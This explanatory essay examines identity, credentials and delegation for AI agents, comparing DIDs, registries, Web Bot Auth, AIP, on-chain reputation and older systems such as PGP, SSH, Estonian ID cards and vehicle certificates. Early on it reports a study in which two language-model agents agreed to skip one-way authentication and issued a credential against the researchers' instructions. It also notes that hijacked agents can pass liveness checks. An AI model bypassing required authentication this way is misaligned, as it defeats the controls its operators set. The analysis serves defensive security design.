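Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, all at the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether agents could run these checks themselves. They set up two simulated organisations with two agents each. In each organisation, one agent issued credentials to the other. The organisations used different software frameworks, and their agents communicated through Agent2Agent, an open protocol for messages between agents. Both organisations looked up DIDs on a public test ledger operated by the Province of British Columbia.

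Each new agent began with a basic credential that identified it as an agent and contained little else. The new agent showed this to its organisation's issuing agent and received a richer credential, which could include its role and permissions. Only the richer credential worked outside the organisation, because outsiders could not look up the key behind the basic one.

Unusually, the researchers let a language model run the whole procedure. The model's instructions described the steps in ordinary language, and it called conventional software to create and check signatures. They did this partly because a model can interpret claims written as free text, so organisations would not have to agree on a common format first.

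The researchers ran the issuing procedure 100 times per model in each organisation, and the procedure between organisations 10 times per model, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and smaller versions of both. Agents based on GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded between organisations and when issuing credentials in one of the two frameworks. In the other framework they often failed, although their instructions were almost the same. Some agents forgot data they had received, and others waited forever instead of moving to the next step. Several times a model left out a field or misspelled an entry while passing a credential along, which made the signature invalid.

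Most of these failures were harmless, since the agents didn't complete the procedure. In one more serious case, an agent failed to prove its identity, but both agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough, and the issuing procedure went ahead against the researchers' instructions. This happened once in more than 800 runs, but nobody was trying to cause it. An attacker who could talk to the agents might succeed more often.

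The ledger lookups and signature checks took less than 1% of the total time, and the models' responses took most of the rest. The researchers plan to handle credentials in ordinary code and leave the model to decide matters such as what to disclose. That seems right even though today's models are much more reliable than those in the study. A program can refuse every unauthenticated caller, and no one can persuade it to make an exception.

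### AgentDID's measurements

Xu and colleagues used ordinary code to check the credentials in AgentDID, and put its DIDs on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the real network. Authenticating an agent took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain to return the DIDs of the agent and its issuers. That delay might be acceptable for booking a flight, but it would seriously slow an agent that calls hundreds of services an hour. A service could save time by storing DID documents, but it might then miss recent changes to them.

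The system then tests the agent's current condition in two ways. In the *readiness probe*, the agent summarises a short text, looks up the time and computes a hash, which shows that its model and tools are working. In the *context check*, both sides compare hashes of their conversation records, which reveals whether the agent has lost or altered part of its record. The whole procedure, including these tests, took about 13.5 seconds, and the time hardly changed when the researchers increased the number of agent pairs running at once from one to 50. This is encouraging, but 50 pairs is a small test for a system intended for millions of agents.

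The two tests can catch an agent that has crashed, lost its memory or exaggerated its abilities. They are less likely to catch one that an attacker has hijacked, because its tools still work and it can hash the shared conversation correctly while following instructions from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues prove that forging an identity is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they also assume that issuers and the parties who set up agents are honest. They call the system "trustless", but the verifier still depends on its list of trusted issuers.

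### KYA-OS and the "birth certificate" proposals

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, is developing a common specification for agent credentials. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated the first version in March 2026. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the foundation renamed it Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) in April. It has three levels:

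- Level 1 works with existing login tokens and identifiers.
- Level 2 requires DIDs, credentials for delegated authority, and revocation.
- Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of credentials throughout their life.

Level 1 makes adoption easier, but a service could conform to it without using any of the mechanisms described above. The foundation also says that organisations can verify each other's agents without prior coordination. This is plausible for checking signatures, but to decide whether to trust an issuer, two organisations still need a registry or some other source that they both accept.

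*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft, proposes a registry modelled on the domain name system. A governance authority would set the rules, a single operator would maintain the worldwide database, and competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their login tokens. Each agent would get a permanent, meaningless identifier such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. At the two highest levels of assurance, every identity would need its own physical security chip or token, so creating a thousand identities would mean buying a thousand devices. Agents with only a software key could join at the lowest level.

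In the May revision, Drake called the registry a "birth certificate office, not a police department". No one could revoke an identity, although services could stop trusting the credentials attached to it. The registry's records don't name anyone responsible for an agent. The October revision forbids the registry to include the operator's contact details and doesn't require an agent to have a human operator. The airline could recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but would need a separate credential to find out whom it could sue.

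At a US defence intelligence conference in August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that agencies had no shared system for identifying people, devices and AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) summarised the need with the same metaphor, a digital birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn. This shows official demand for agent identities, but it is weak support for VCs specifically, because Cossa was discussing access to government networks, where one authority can decide which issuers everybody has to accept.

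### The browser makers' objections

In 2021, Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) proposed to make DIDs an official standard. Their main complaint was that the standard defined the format of a DID document but left the methods for creating and finding one to separate specifications. Developers had written about a hundred of these, and nothing ensured that software built for one would work with another. Mozilla also objected to methods that relied on energy-intensive blockchains. The W3C's director overruled the objections in June 2022 but encouraged the working group to standardise some methods next.

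The two prototypes suggest that the complaint still applies. The Berlin agents use one kind of ledger and AgentDID another, so an airline that wanted to accept both would need software for each. The Berlin team used the Universal Resolver, a program that provides one interface to many DID methods. This solves much of the engineering problem, but the airline then has to trust whoever runs the resolver, since a false answer could substitute an attacker's key. An industry could instead agree on one or two methods. The web method is the simplest candidate, though it makes the DID depend on a domain name and on the CA that issues the website's certificate.

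The lack of browser support matters less for agents than it did for people. Alice can't easily add a new identity system to her browser, but the airline can install one on its own servers.

### A registry is also a central authority

Critics are right that the trust registry brings back a central authority, although many supporters describe DIDs and VCs as decentralised. Whoever controls the registry can make every credential from an issuer useless by removing one entry. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on the ledger and on the issuers, and that nobody has settled how to choose trustworthy issuers or what legal framework should govern them.

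Drake's proposal has become more centralised. The May revision allowed several registry operators and let organisations run their own registries. The October revision permits only one operator, because an owner could otherwise use the same chip to get a new identity from each registry. To limit that operator's power, the draft calls for backup copies of the database and a way to transfer it to a successor.

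The better reply to the critics is that a registry's authority can be narrow. A registry of travel regulators has no authority over insurers, and an airline can consult different registries for different claims or overrule an entry it distrusts. This gives the airline more control than Alice has over the CAs in her browser, but it also means more work, and no issuer of agent credentials is yet accepted widely enough to make the choice easy.

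Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an attacker who compromises an issuer could get it to certify a swapped model. They propose comparing an agent's behaviour with what its declared model should produce, so that a service could notice the swap without relying on the issuer. This could help check claims about the model, but the airline couldn't tell from the booking agent's behaviour whether the travel company has a licence.

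## The case for self-issued identity, alone or tied to a domain name

Under both earlier approaches, an outside issuer has to vouch for the travel company, and a careless or compromised issuer can vouch for an impostor. Supporters of self-issued identity want to remove the issuer. The travel company generates a key, its agent signs with it, and the airline decides how far to trust that key by watching what its holder does.

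Anyone can create a key without permission, so a start-up in a country with no recognised registry can do it as easily as a company in Frankfurt. There is no issuer for hackers to break into or for a government to pressure. An agent can give each of its sub-agents a key in a fraction of a second, even if the sub-agent will exist for only a minute. Supporters also think that conduct is better evidence than paperwork, because the airline can learn more about how the travel company treats it from a year of paid bookings than from a licence that a regulator once granted.

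Another alternative to self-issued keys is no authentication at all. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 servers offering tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol authenticated their callers.

### An identifier made from a key

A certificate authority (CA) has to bind a name to a key because anyone could claim the name. A *self-certifying identifier* needs no such statement, because software computes the name from the key:

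1. The agent's software generates a key pair.
2. It hashes the public key and uses the result as the agent's identifier.
3. When the agent calls the airline, it sends the identifier and the public key.
4. The airline hashes the public key and confirms that the result matches the identifier.
5. The agent proves possession of the private key by signing a challenge from the airline.

An impostor can copy the identifier and the public key but can't sign the challenge. If the impostor sends a different public key, the hash in step 4 won't match. With a 256-bit hash, finding another key that matches would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Some schemes use the public key itself as the identifier, so the airline can skip step 4.

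A correct answer proves that the caller can use the same key as before. It doesn't show who the caller is, or that the agent is unchanged, since the travel company may have replaced the model or copied the key to other machines. A new key produces a new identifier, so an operator that loses its key also loses the history tied to the old identifier, unless the scheme includes a way to recover.

### PGP's web of trust

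Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program, in 1991. Each user generates their own key and chooses their own trust anchors, the people they trust to vouch for other users' keys. If Bob shows Carol his passport and his key's fingerprint, Carol can sign his key. Alice, who has never met Bob, tells her software how much she trusts Carol to check keys before signing them. By default GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, accepts Bob's key if one person Alice fully trusts has signed it, or three she partly trusts.

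This *web of trust* suited groups whose members met in person, such as the volunteers who maintain the Debian operating system, but few other people joined it. In 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and only four managed it. Software agents would not have that difficulty, but the ease of making signatures would be a problem for them. In 2019, attackers added tens of thousands of worthless signatures to two well-known developers' keys on the public key servers, and GnuPG could stop working for anyone who downloaded those keys.

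Someone who signs a PGP key also vouches only that it belongs to a certain person. If another airline signed the travel company's key, Alice's airline would know whose key it was, but not whether the company pays its bills.

### SPKI/SDSI: permissions for keys

Carl Ellison, who co-wrote "Ten Risks of PKI", had already worked on an alternative. His Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) merged with the Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure (SDSI), which Ronald Rivest and Butler Lampson proposed in 1996. In the combined system the key itself is the principal, which here means the entity that a credential names. Names are local, like the contacts in a phone. The airline might call the travel company's key "partner", and the company might call its agent's key "booking". The airline can then refer to the agent as "partner's booking", which is unambiguous even if other companies also have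 agents called "booking".

A service can also give permissions directly to a key. In *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999), Ellison and his co-authors reduce each such certificate to five parts: the issuer *I*, the subject *S*, whether the subject may delegate *D*, the authority granted *A*, and the period of validity *V*. Two certificates combine as follows:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

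The rule applies only if S₁ = I₂ and D₁ allows delegation. For example, the airline lets the travel company's key buy tickets for up to €5,000 each until the end of the year, and lets it delegate that permission. The company then lets its agent's key buy tickets for up to €400 today. Together, the two certificates let the agent's key buy tickets from the airline for up to €400 today. Adding certificates to a chain can never increase its authority, because each step keeps only what both certificates allow.

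The chain starts with the airline's own key, so the airline needs no outside trust anchor. But somebody at the airline still has to decide whether the company's key should get a €5,000 limit, and SPKI/SDSI doesn't help with that. Browser makers had already built their products around CAs, and SPKI/SDSI was never widely used. It may suit agents better than it suited people, because a program that runs for five minutes needs a permission more than a name.

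### Trust on first use

Administrators use SSH, which Tatu Ylönen released in 1995, to log in to remote computers. The first time they connect to a server, SSH shows them the fingerprint of the server's key and asks whether to continue. If they accept, SSH stores the key and prominently warns them if the server ever presents a different one. This is called *trust on first use*. An attacker who intercepts the first connection can substitute a false key, but one who intercepts only a later connection will trigger the warning. SSH became the standard remote login tool without relying on a CA, which is probably the best evidence that self-issued keys can work on a large scale.

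An administrator already knows which server they want to reach and only needs to be sure that it is the same one each time. The airline's position is harder because its call comes from a stranger. Remembering the stranger's key lets the airline recognise them next time, but doesn't help it decide whether to deal with them now.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The form of self-issued identity now spreading among agents is tied to a domain name. Under *Web Bot Auth*, the operator signs each web request with a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its domain. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. At the time, websites identified automated visitors by a label that any program can copy, or by internet addresses that cloud customers share. Cloudflare argued that using secret tokens instead would be impractical because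 developers would have to maintain a separate token for each website.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current specification. The table shows how it applies to a request from the booking agent.

| Part of the request | In the booking example | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service's address | airline.example | Always, either the domain or the full address |
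| Where to find the signer's keys | https://travel.example | Always |
| Times of signing and expiry | 10:00 and 10:01 | Always; the recommended maximum is 24 hours |
| Key identifier | A hash of the public key | Always |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Always |
| Method and path | A new booking, sent to /bookings | Only if the operator chooses |
| Body | Alice's name, the flight and the price | Only if the agent adds a hash of the body and signs that |

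The airline handles the request in five steps:

1. It reads the signature, the list of signed parts and the address of the signer's keys. It can ignore any signature with a different tag.
2. It looks in its stored records for a key that has this identifier and came from this address. If it finds none, it downloads the current list from a reserved path on travel.example, over an encrypted connection and without following redirects.
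3. It selects the key whose hash matches the identifier.
4. It reconstructs the signed text from the request, verifies the signature and checks that it hasn't expired.
5. It attributes the request to travel.example and applies its own rules, such as a limit on searches per minute.

In step 2, the airline has to match both the key and the address. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own domain, let the airline store it, and sign a request with that key while naming travel.example as the source. The signature would pass, and the airline would blame the travel company. The travel company couldn't detect this, because the airline would never have downloaded the company's list.

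The optional rows are important for a purchase. If the signature covers only the airline's domain, anyone who sees the request, such as in a proxy's logs, can reuse the signature for a different booking until it expires. The travel company should therefore sign the method, the path and a hash of the body, and choose a short expiry. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures.

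Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that he and a colleague feared the mechanism might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. Meunier and Major's September 2026 draft instead keeps signatures independent of the connection, so that a request can pass through proxies and still be verifiable.

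### What the domain name adds

In Web Bot Auth, the identifier is the address of the key list. The travel company can add a new key to the list, remove the old one later, and remain the same customer in the airline's records. If the airline has a key but can't connect it to an address, it uses the key's hash instead, which is a plain self-certifying identifier and changes when the key does.

This makes the identity only partly self-issued. The airline relies on the domain name system to find the travel company's server, and on a CA's certificate to confirm that the server belongs to travel.example. Meunier and Major acknowledge that all authority over the domain comes from the encrypted connection to that server. Anyone who gains control of the domain, for instance by hijacking a domain registry, can publish their own keys.

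In return, the travel company avoids the main difficulty with using client certificates for agents, which is that public CAs are phasing them out. Web Bot Auth needs only an ordinary website certificate, which public CAs will continue to issue. The airline also doesn't have to choose private CAs and install their roots. This makes Web Bot Auth considerably more practical than mutual TLS for recognising agents across company boundaries.

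A valid signature still doesn't show who runs the domain, whether the agent is harmless or whether Alice authorised the purchase. The attacker with the look-alike supplier domain could produce valid signatures. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its domain and register another for a few euros. Meunier and Major accept this and say they designed the protocol for honest operators who want services to recognise them.

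### Who signs, and whom the signature names

The IETF chartered a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The draft may still change before it becomes a standard, but large companies are already using Web Bot Auth. Rijo, who runs a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser service for agents sign their requests. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same foundation. Google signs only some requests, calls its implementation experimental, and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses by default.

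Meta appears to have joined them around 12 October. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, saw signed requests from Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Segura gave no figures but called the number relatively small, and Meta had announced nothing. So adoption is broad among the largest companies, but many of their requests are still unsigned.

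The signature may also identify the wrong party. When individual users direct an agent, the platform that hosts the agent or its browser signs the requests, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains. If the travel company ran its booking agent on Amazon's service, the airline would learn only that the request came from that service, which many other businesses use. Amazon plans to offer each customer its own key. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) described intermediaries that hide the user as a general problem. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one response, a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. The airline could then block one abusive customer without blocking everyone on the platform, though the hash alone wouldn't give it the customer's name.

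Other agents don't sign. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services and businesses that some agents will work inside a customer's ordinary browser session, where they may be indistinguishable from the customer. He recommends protecting the action itself with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo mistakes. Meunier and Major likewise caution that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. An operator has a reason to sign only if services treat recognised agents better. On Cloudflare's network, better treatment depends partly on a list of approved bots that Cloudflare controls, which Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises as gatekeeping.

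### The Agent Identity Protocol

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. Prakash, a researcher at the Indian School of Business, designed the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) to combine self-issued identities with permissions that shrink at each step, much as in SPKI. Long-lived agents get an identifier based on a domain name. A short-lived sub-agent gets one that is simply its public key. The booking agent could pass the payment step to a sub-agent like this:

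1. The travel company signs a token that lets the booking agent search and pay, up to €400, for the next 30 minutes.
2. The booking agent generates a key pair for the sub-agent. It adds a block to the token that names the new public key, permits only payment, lowers the limit to the €380 fare and gives a reason. It signs the block with its own key.
3. The sub-agent presents the token to the payment service.
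4. The service verifies every signature back to the travel company's published key, and rejects the token if any block tries to widen the permissions before it.

Nobody outside the travel company has to issue anything, and the sub-agent's identity becomes useless when the token expires.

AIP's cryptographic checks are too fast to slow agents down noticeably. Prakash's Rust software verified a single-step token in 0.049 milliseconds and a token with five delegations in under a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average run time of 2.75 seconds. AgentDID took about 6.5 seconds to authenticate an agent. The comparison favors AIP, though, because Prakash ran the tests on one computer, and a service that doesn't know the travel company would first have to download the company's key over the internet.

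Prakash also tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and AIP stopped all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but they let an agent delegate further than allowed or delegate without giving a reason. AIP's perfect score is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because each attack broke a rule that AIP explicitly checks. As Prakash acknowledges, AIP can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. As with GLEIF's mandates, somebody also has to track what the sub-agent has spent.

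### The booking agent's first and hundredth visits

How much a self-issued identity is worth to the airline depends mostly on how long the airline has known it.

| | Key alone | Key published at travel.example |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | The caller holds a key that the airline has never seen | The airline can also look at the company's website and the age of its domain |
| Hundredth visit | The same key made 99 earlier visits | The same domain made 99 earlier visits, even if its keys have changed |
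| After a dispute | The airline can block the key | The airline can block the domain and try to find out who owns it |
| Cost of starting again under a new identity | Almost nothing | The price of another domain name |

On the first visit, the airline might let the booking agent search for flights and buy tickets with immediate payment, but not hold a seat without paying. That is enough to book Alice's flight to Lisbon. Over the following year the agent returns 98 times. Two payments fail, and the travel company settles both within a day. By the hundredth visit, the airline has a record of the agent's behavior that no issuer could have provided, and it might let the agent hold seats for 24 hours or pay monthly.

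The airline can't let every new key hold a seat, because somebody with a thousand keys could then hold a thousand seats. Honest newcomers get poor terms because dishonest customers can always come back as newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem. Once a company has a long record and the airline extends it €20,000 of monthly credit, a thief who steals the key can spend that credit, and so can an operator who has decided to disappear. The record protects the airline only while future business with the airline is worth more to the company than the credit it could run off with.

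Many operators will never make a hundred visits to the same service. An agent that books one trip a year with each of fifty airlines builds almost no history with any of them.

### ERC-8004 and shared reputation

The airline could offer newcomers better terms if it knew how they had behaved elsewhere. ERC-8004, a proposed standard running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, is meant to make this possible without a central authority. Anyone can register an agent and receive a digital token that represents it. Whoever controls the token's key controls the identity and can sell it. A separate registry collects ratings from other users. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026.

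Most of these are probably not working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations made on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file listing at least one service. More than half of those on Ethereum had no description. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little use.

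The ratings are less useful still. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the software accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating of

x = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit several ratings of 100. Reaching the target would then take

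k = ⌈n(t − m) / (100 − t)⌉

of them. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The only rule against self-praise stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, and an owner can get around that by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such cases by tracing where reviewers' wallets got their first funds. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as likely Sybils because they shared a source. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place, but the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and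 labels. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

ERC-8004's designers did warn against averaging unfiltered ratings, and they expected others to build filters. Little money is at stake so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a payment behind each rating, and limiting the influence of each funder or verified identity. Proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive without involving an issuer, but relying on verified identities would require one again.

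*AgentValve* (2026) instead proposes something like PGP's web of trust with amounts of money attached. Agents set limits on how much they will risk on others. An attacker who creates a thousand new identities can't raise the total that honest agents have extended to the attacker's part of the network, which caps the damage from a Sybil attack. But an honest travel company that nobody in the network knows would start with a limit of zero, so its first visit to the airline would be no easier than before.

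## How a software agent differs from a person or a vehicle

An airline can use an agent's year of paid bookings to judge the next one only if the same party still holds the key and still behaves the same way. Older identity systems could rely on something outside the credential to establish that continuity. A person has one body and a legal name, and a car has a registered owner and a security chip that stays in the vehicle. Signed software is the closest precedent for an AI agent, but it has a worse record than identity systems for people or vehicles.

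### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia has about 1.3 million people and nearly as many identity cards. Each card has a chip containing private keys, and its holder enters a PIN to log in to a service or sign a document. A thief needs both the card and the PIN to impersonate the holder. Someone who loses a card can get another by proving their identity to the police.

In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues discovered a flaw in key-generation software from the chipmaker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software chose the primes with too little randomness, so an attacker could work them out from the product. According to *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 rented cores.

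The researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority, which published the main dates in *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and the final figures in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | The researchers warn the authority about roughly 800,000 cards |
| 25 October | The authority releases a software update |
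| 3 November | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 8 December | Holders have updated about 330,000 cards |
| End of March 2018 | Holders have renewed 494,000 cards, including 95% of those in electronic use |
| 1 April | The government revokes the certificates of almost 300,000 remaining cards |

The vulnerable certificates stayed in use for 65 days after the warning, but the authority knows of no one who exploited them. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), it credits the repair largely to earlier design choices. The chips had several cryptographic libraries, so the update could switch to one without the flaw. Holders could install the update at home with a card reader. Estonia could also suspend certificates and restore them later, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. By 28 March, holders had renewed 339,000 cards remotely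 and 132,000 at police service points, according to *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018). *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*, from ERR News, explains that some older cards had to be updated in person for technical reasons.

Documents that people had already signed stayed valid. Estonian signatures carry a trusted timestamp, so holders could prove they had signed before the flaw became known, as the security company Cybernetica explains.

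A second fault let some cardholders impersonate each other. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, searched the public repository of card certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chips and, in several cases, had put the same key in different people's cards. The faulty process was used to renew over 74,000 cards, of which about 12,500 were still valid, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. The police voided the certificates of those 12,500 cards, although the manufacturer denied breaking the rules.

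In both cases, the authorities knew who each holder was, and the holders were still there after their credentials had failed.

### Certificates for cars

A number plate lets the police find a car's registered owner. The US Department of Transportation and several carmakers designed a separate identity system for the radio messages that cars send each other. A car would broadcast its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second so that nearby cars could warn their drivers of a collision. Receiving cars would check a certificate sent with the message to confirm that it came from genuine equipment. But if all of a car's messages carried the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow the car around a city.

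The Security Credential Management System, which Brecht and colleagues described in 2018, addresses this with *pseudonym certificates*, which don't name the car or its owner. The car's radio unit first gets a long-lived enrolment certificate, which it uses only to request others. It then receives 20 pseudonym certificates for each week, up to three years in advance, and keeps the private keys in tamper-resistant hardware. While driving, it switches between that week's certificates every few minutes.

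Three years' supply is 3,120 certificates, and listing them all to revoke one faulty car would quickly make the revocation list unmanageable. Each certificate therefore contains a *linkage value*. Two separate organisations, the linkage authorities, each choose a random secret seed for the car and hash it once a week. In simplified form, authority *a* computes the seed for week *i* as

sₐ(i) = H(sₐ(i − 1))

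and the linkage value of certificate *j* in that week is

L(i, j) = E(s₁(i), j) ⊕ E(s₂(i), j)

Here H is a hash function, E(s, j) encrypts the number *j* with the seed *s* as the key, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. Without both seeds, the linkage values look random. Anyone who has both seeds for week *i* can compute every linkage value for that week and all later weeks, but can't reverse the hash to identify the car's earlier trips.

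This makes it possible to remove a misbehaving car with one entry:

1. Another car notices an implausible message, such as one placing the sender in a spot that it occupies itself. It reports the message and the attached certificate.
2. A misbehaviour authority compares reports and decides whether the sender is faulty or hacked.
3. The authority asks the other organisations to trace the certificate to the car's two seeds and its enrolment certificate. None of them has enough information to do this alone.
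4. The authority publishes the two seeds for the current week. Other cars compute the linkage values and ignore any message whose certificate contains one.
5. The organisation that handles certificate requests refuses to give the car any more.

A hacked car could use its 20 current certificates to pose as 20 cars, which might be enough to simulate a traffic jam. The design allows this small Sybil risk to protect privacy and relies on the hardware to make it rare. Evidence of how the system works in practice comes mostly from pilot projects, because US regulators proposed in 2017 to require the radios in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

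### Signed programs

A software publisher signs a program by hashing its file and signing the hash. Windows can then check who published the program and whether anyone has changed it since. The same signature works for every copy, so it doesn't identify the computer running the program or the person using it.

Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017), in *Certified Malware*, measured how often attackers misused such signatures. Unlike web certificates, code-signing certificates don't appear in public logs, so the researchers started with files that Symantec's security software had recorded on customers' computers and looked them up on VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. They found 325 signed malicious programs, of which 189 had valid signatures made with 111 different certificates. Most of those certificates belonged to legitimate publishers whose keys attackers had apparently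 stolen. In other cases, criminals had persuaded a CA to issue a certificate in a real company's name.

The other 136 signatures were invalid, many because attackers had copied them from legitimate programs. Windows could detect this, but many antivirus products didn't check the signatures properly and became less likely to flag the malware.

*The Broken Shield* (Kim et al., 2018) combined seven datasets to study certificate revocation. It estimated that even a large antivirus company saw only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates. Certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it had appeared.

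Some malware's signatures stayed valid even then. Windows, like Estonia, uses timestamps to protect signatures made before a key became unsafe, so the CA has to backdate the revocation to before the first malicious signature. If the date is too late, Windows continues to accept malware signed before it. Estonia avoided this problem because it knew when the flaw had become public, but a publisher often doesn't know when its key was stolen.

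### What an agent lacks

Otsuka and colleagues compare humans and AI agents on what their identity consists of, how long it lasts, how others can verify it, and what legal standing they have. The table adapts that comparison and adds cars and signed programs.

| | Person | Car | Signed program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The body | The vehicle and its security chip | The signed file | At most the model's weights, until someone updates them |
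| Number of copies | One | One | Any number, all identical | Any number, each with its own conversation and instructions |
| How to check it later | Face or fingerprints | Inspection | Hash of the file | Hashes of some parts; no dependable test of behaviour |
| Who answers for it | Usually the person | Usually the owner or driver | The publisher, within limits | The operator, if the service can find out who that is |

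Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot build identity systems for agents by extending those for humans, and must start from first principles. NIST is more optimistic, and describes many of the problems as ones that identity systems have had for decades. Otsuka and colleagues are right that fingerprints and passports offer little guidance, but engineers have identified programs without them for decades, and some of their methods work for agents with little change.

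### Copies that share a key

A copy of the booking agent that includes its private key passes the airline's challenge. The airline can't detect the copy the way Parsovs detected Estonia's duplicate keys, by finding the same public key in two people's certificates, because the agent and its copy present the same certificate. It also can't treat simultaneous logins from distant places as a sign of theft, as a bank might with a human customer, because the travel company may run ten copies of the agent during a busy hour.

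Each running copy of the booking agent can have its own key, as each car does. The copy generates the key and gets a short-lived certificate from the company, as programs do under SPIFFE. The airline can then tell the copies apart in its log, and a thief who steals one key can impersonate only one of them. However, the travel company decides how many copies to certify, whereas in the car system an outside issuer limits each vehicle to 20 certificates a week. If the airline wants to limit how many seats the agent can hold, it should apply the limit to the company, because the company could get around a per-copy limit by starting more copies.

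### Agents that exist for seconds

In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or should last only as long as its task. The car system combines a long-lived enrolment certificate, kept in the background, with short-lived certificates for daily use. The travel company could similarly keep a permanent identity and issue each agent a certificate that expires within minutes. Short-lived certificates are easier to provide for agents than for cars, which need a supply in advance because they may be out of contact for long periods.

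The number of identities is large but manageable. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for each human identity. These include ordinary programs as well as agents. For comparison, the car system's designers planned for about 1,000 certificates per vehicle per year.

Estonia's repair process doesn't work for short-lived agents. Its cardholders had five months to respond to a notice, but an agent that bought Alice's ticket in 40 seconds will have stopped running by the time anyone finds a fault in its key. Excluding agents based on misbehaviour reports has the same problem, because the agent may no longer exist when enough reports have arrived. The airline's records therefore have to link each short-lived certificate to the travel company, which will still exist after the agent is gone.

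### Agents that create sub-agents

Identity cards and car certificates are not designed for holders that can create more holders, as a software agent can. Signed software is a closer comparison, because a signed program can download and run another program. The signature covers only the first program, and attackers have used harmless-looking signed programs to launch malware.

The booking agent's payment sub-agent therefore needs its own credential. SPKI/SDSI's rule that permissions can only shrink with each delegation applies to agents almost unchanged. The rule matters more for agents because a person who delegates a task usually chooses whom to trust, while an agent may create dozens of sub-agents without anyone checking. The travel company also needs a way to withdraw permission from all of them at once.

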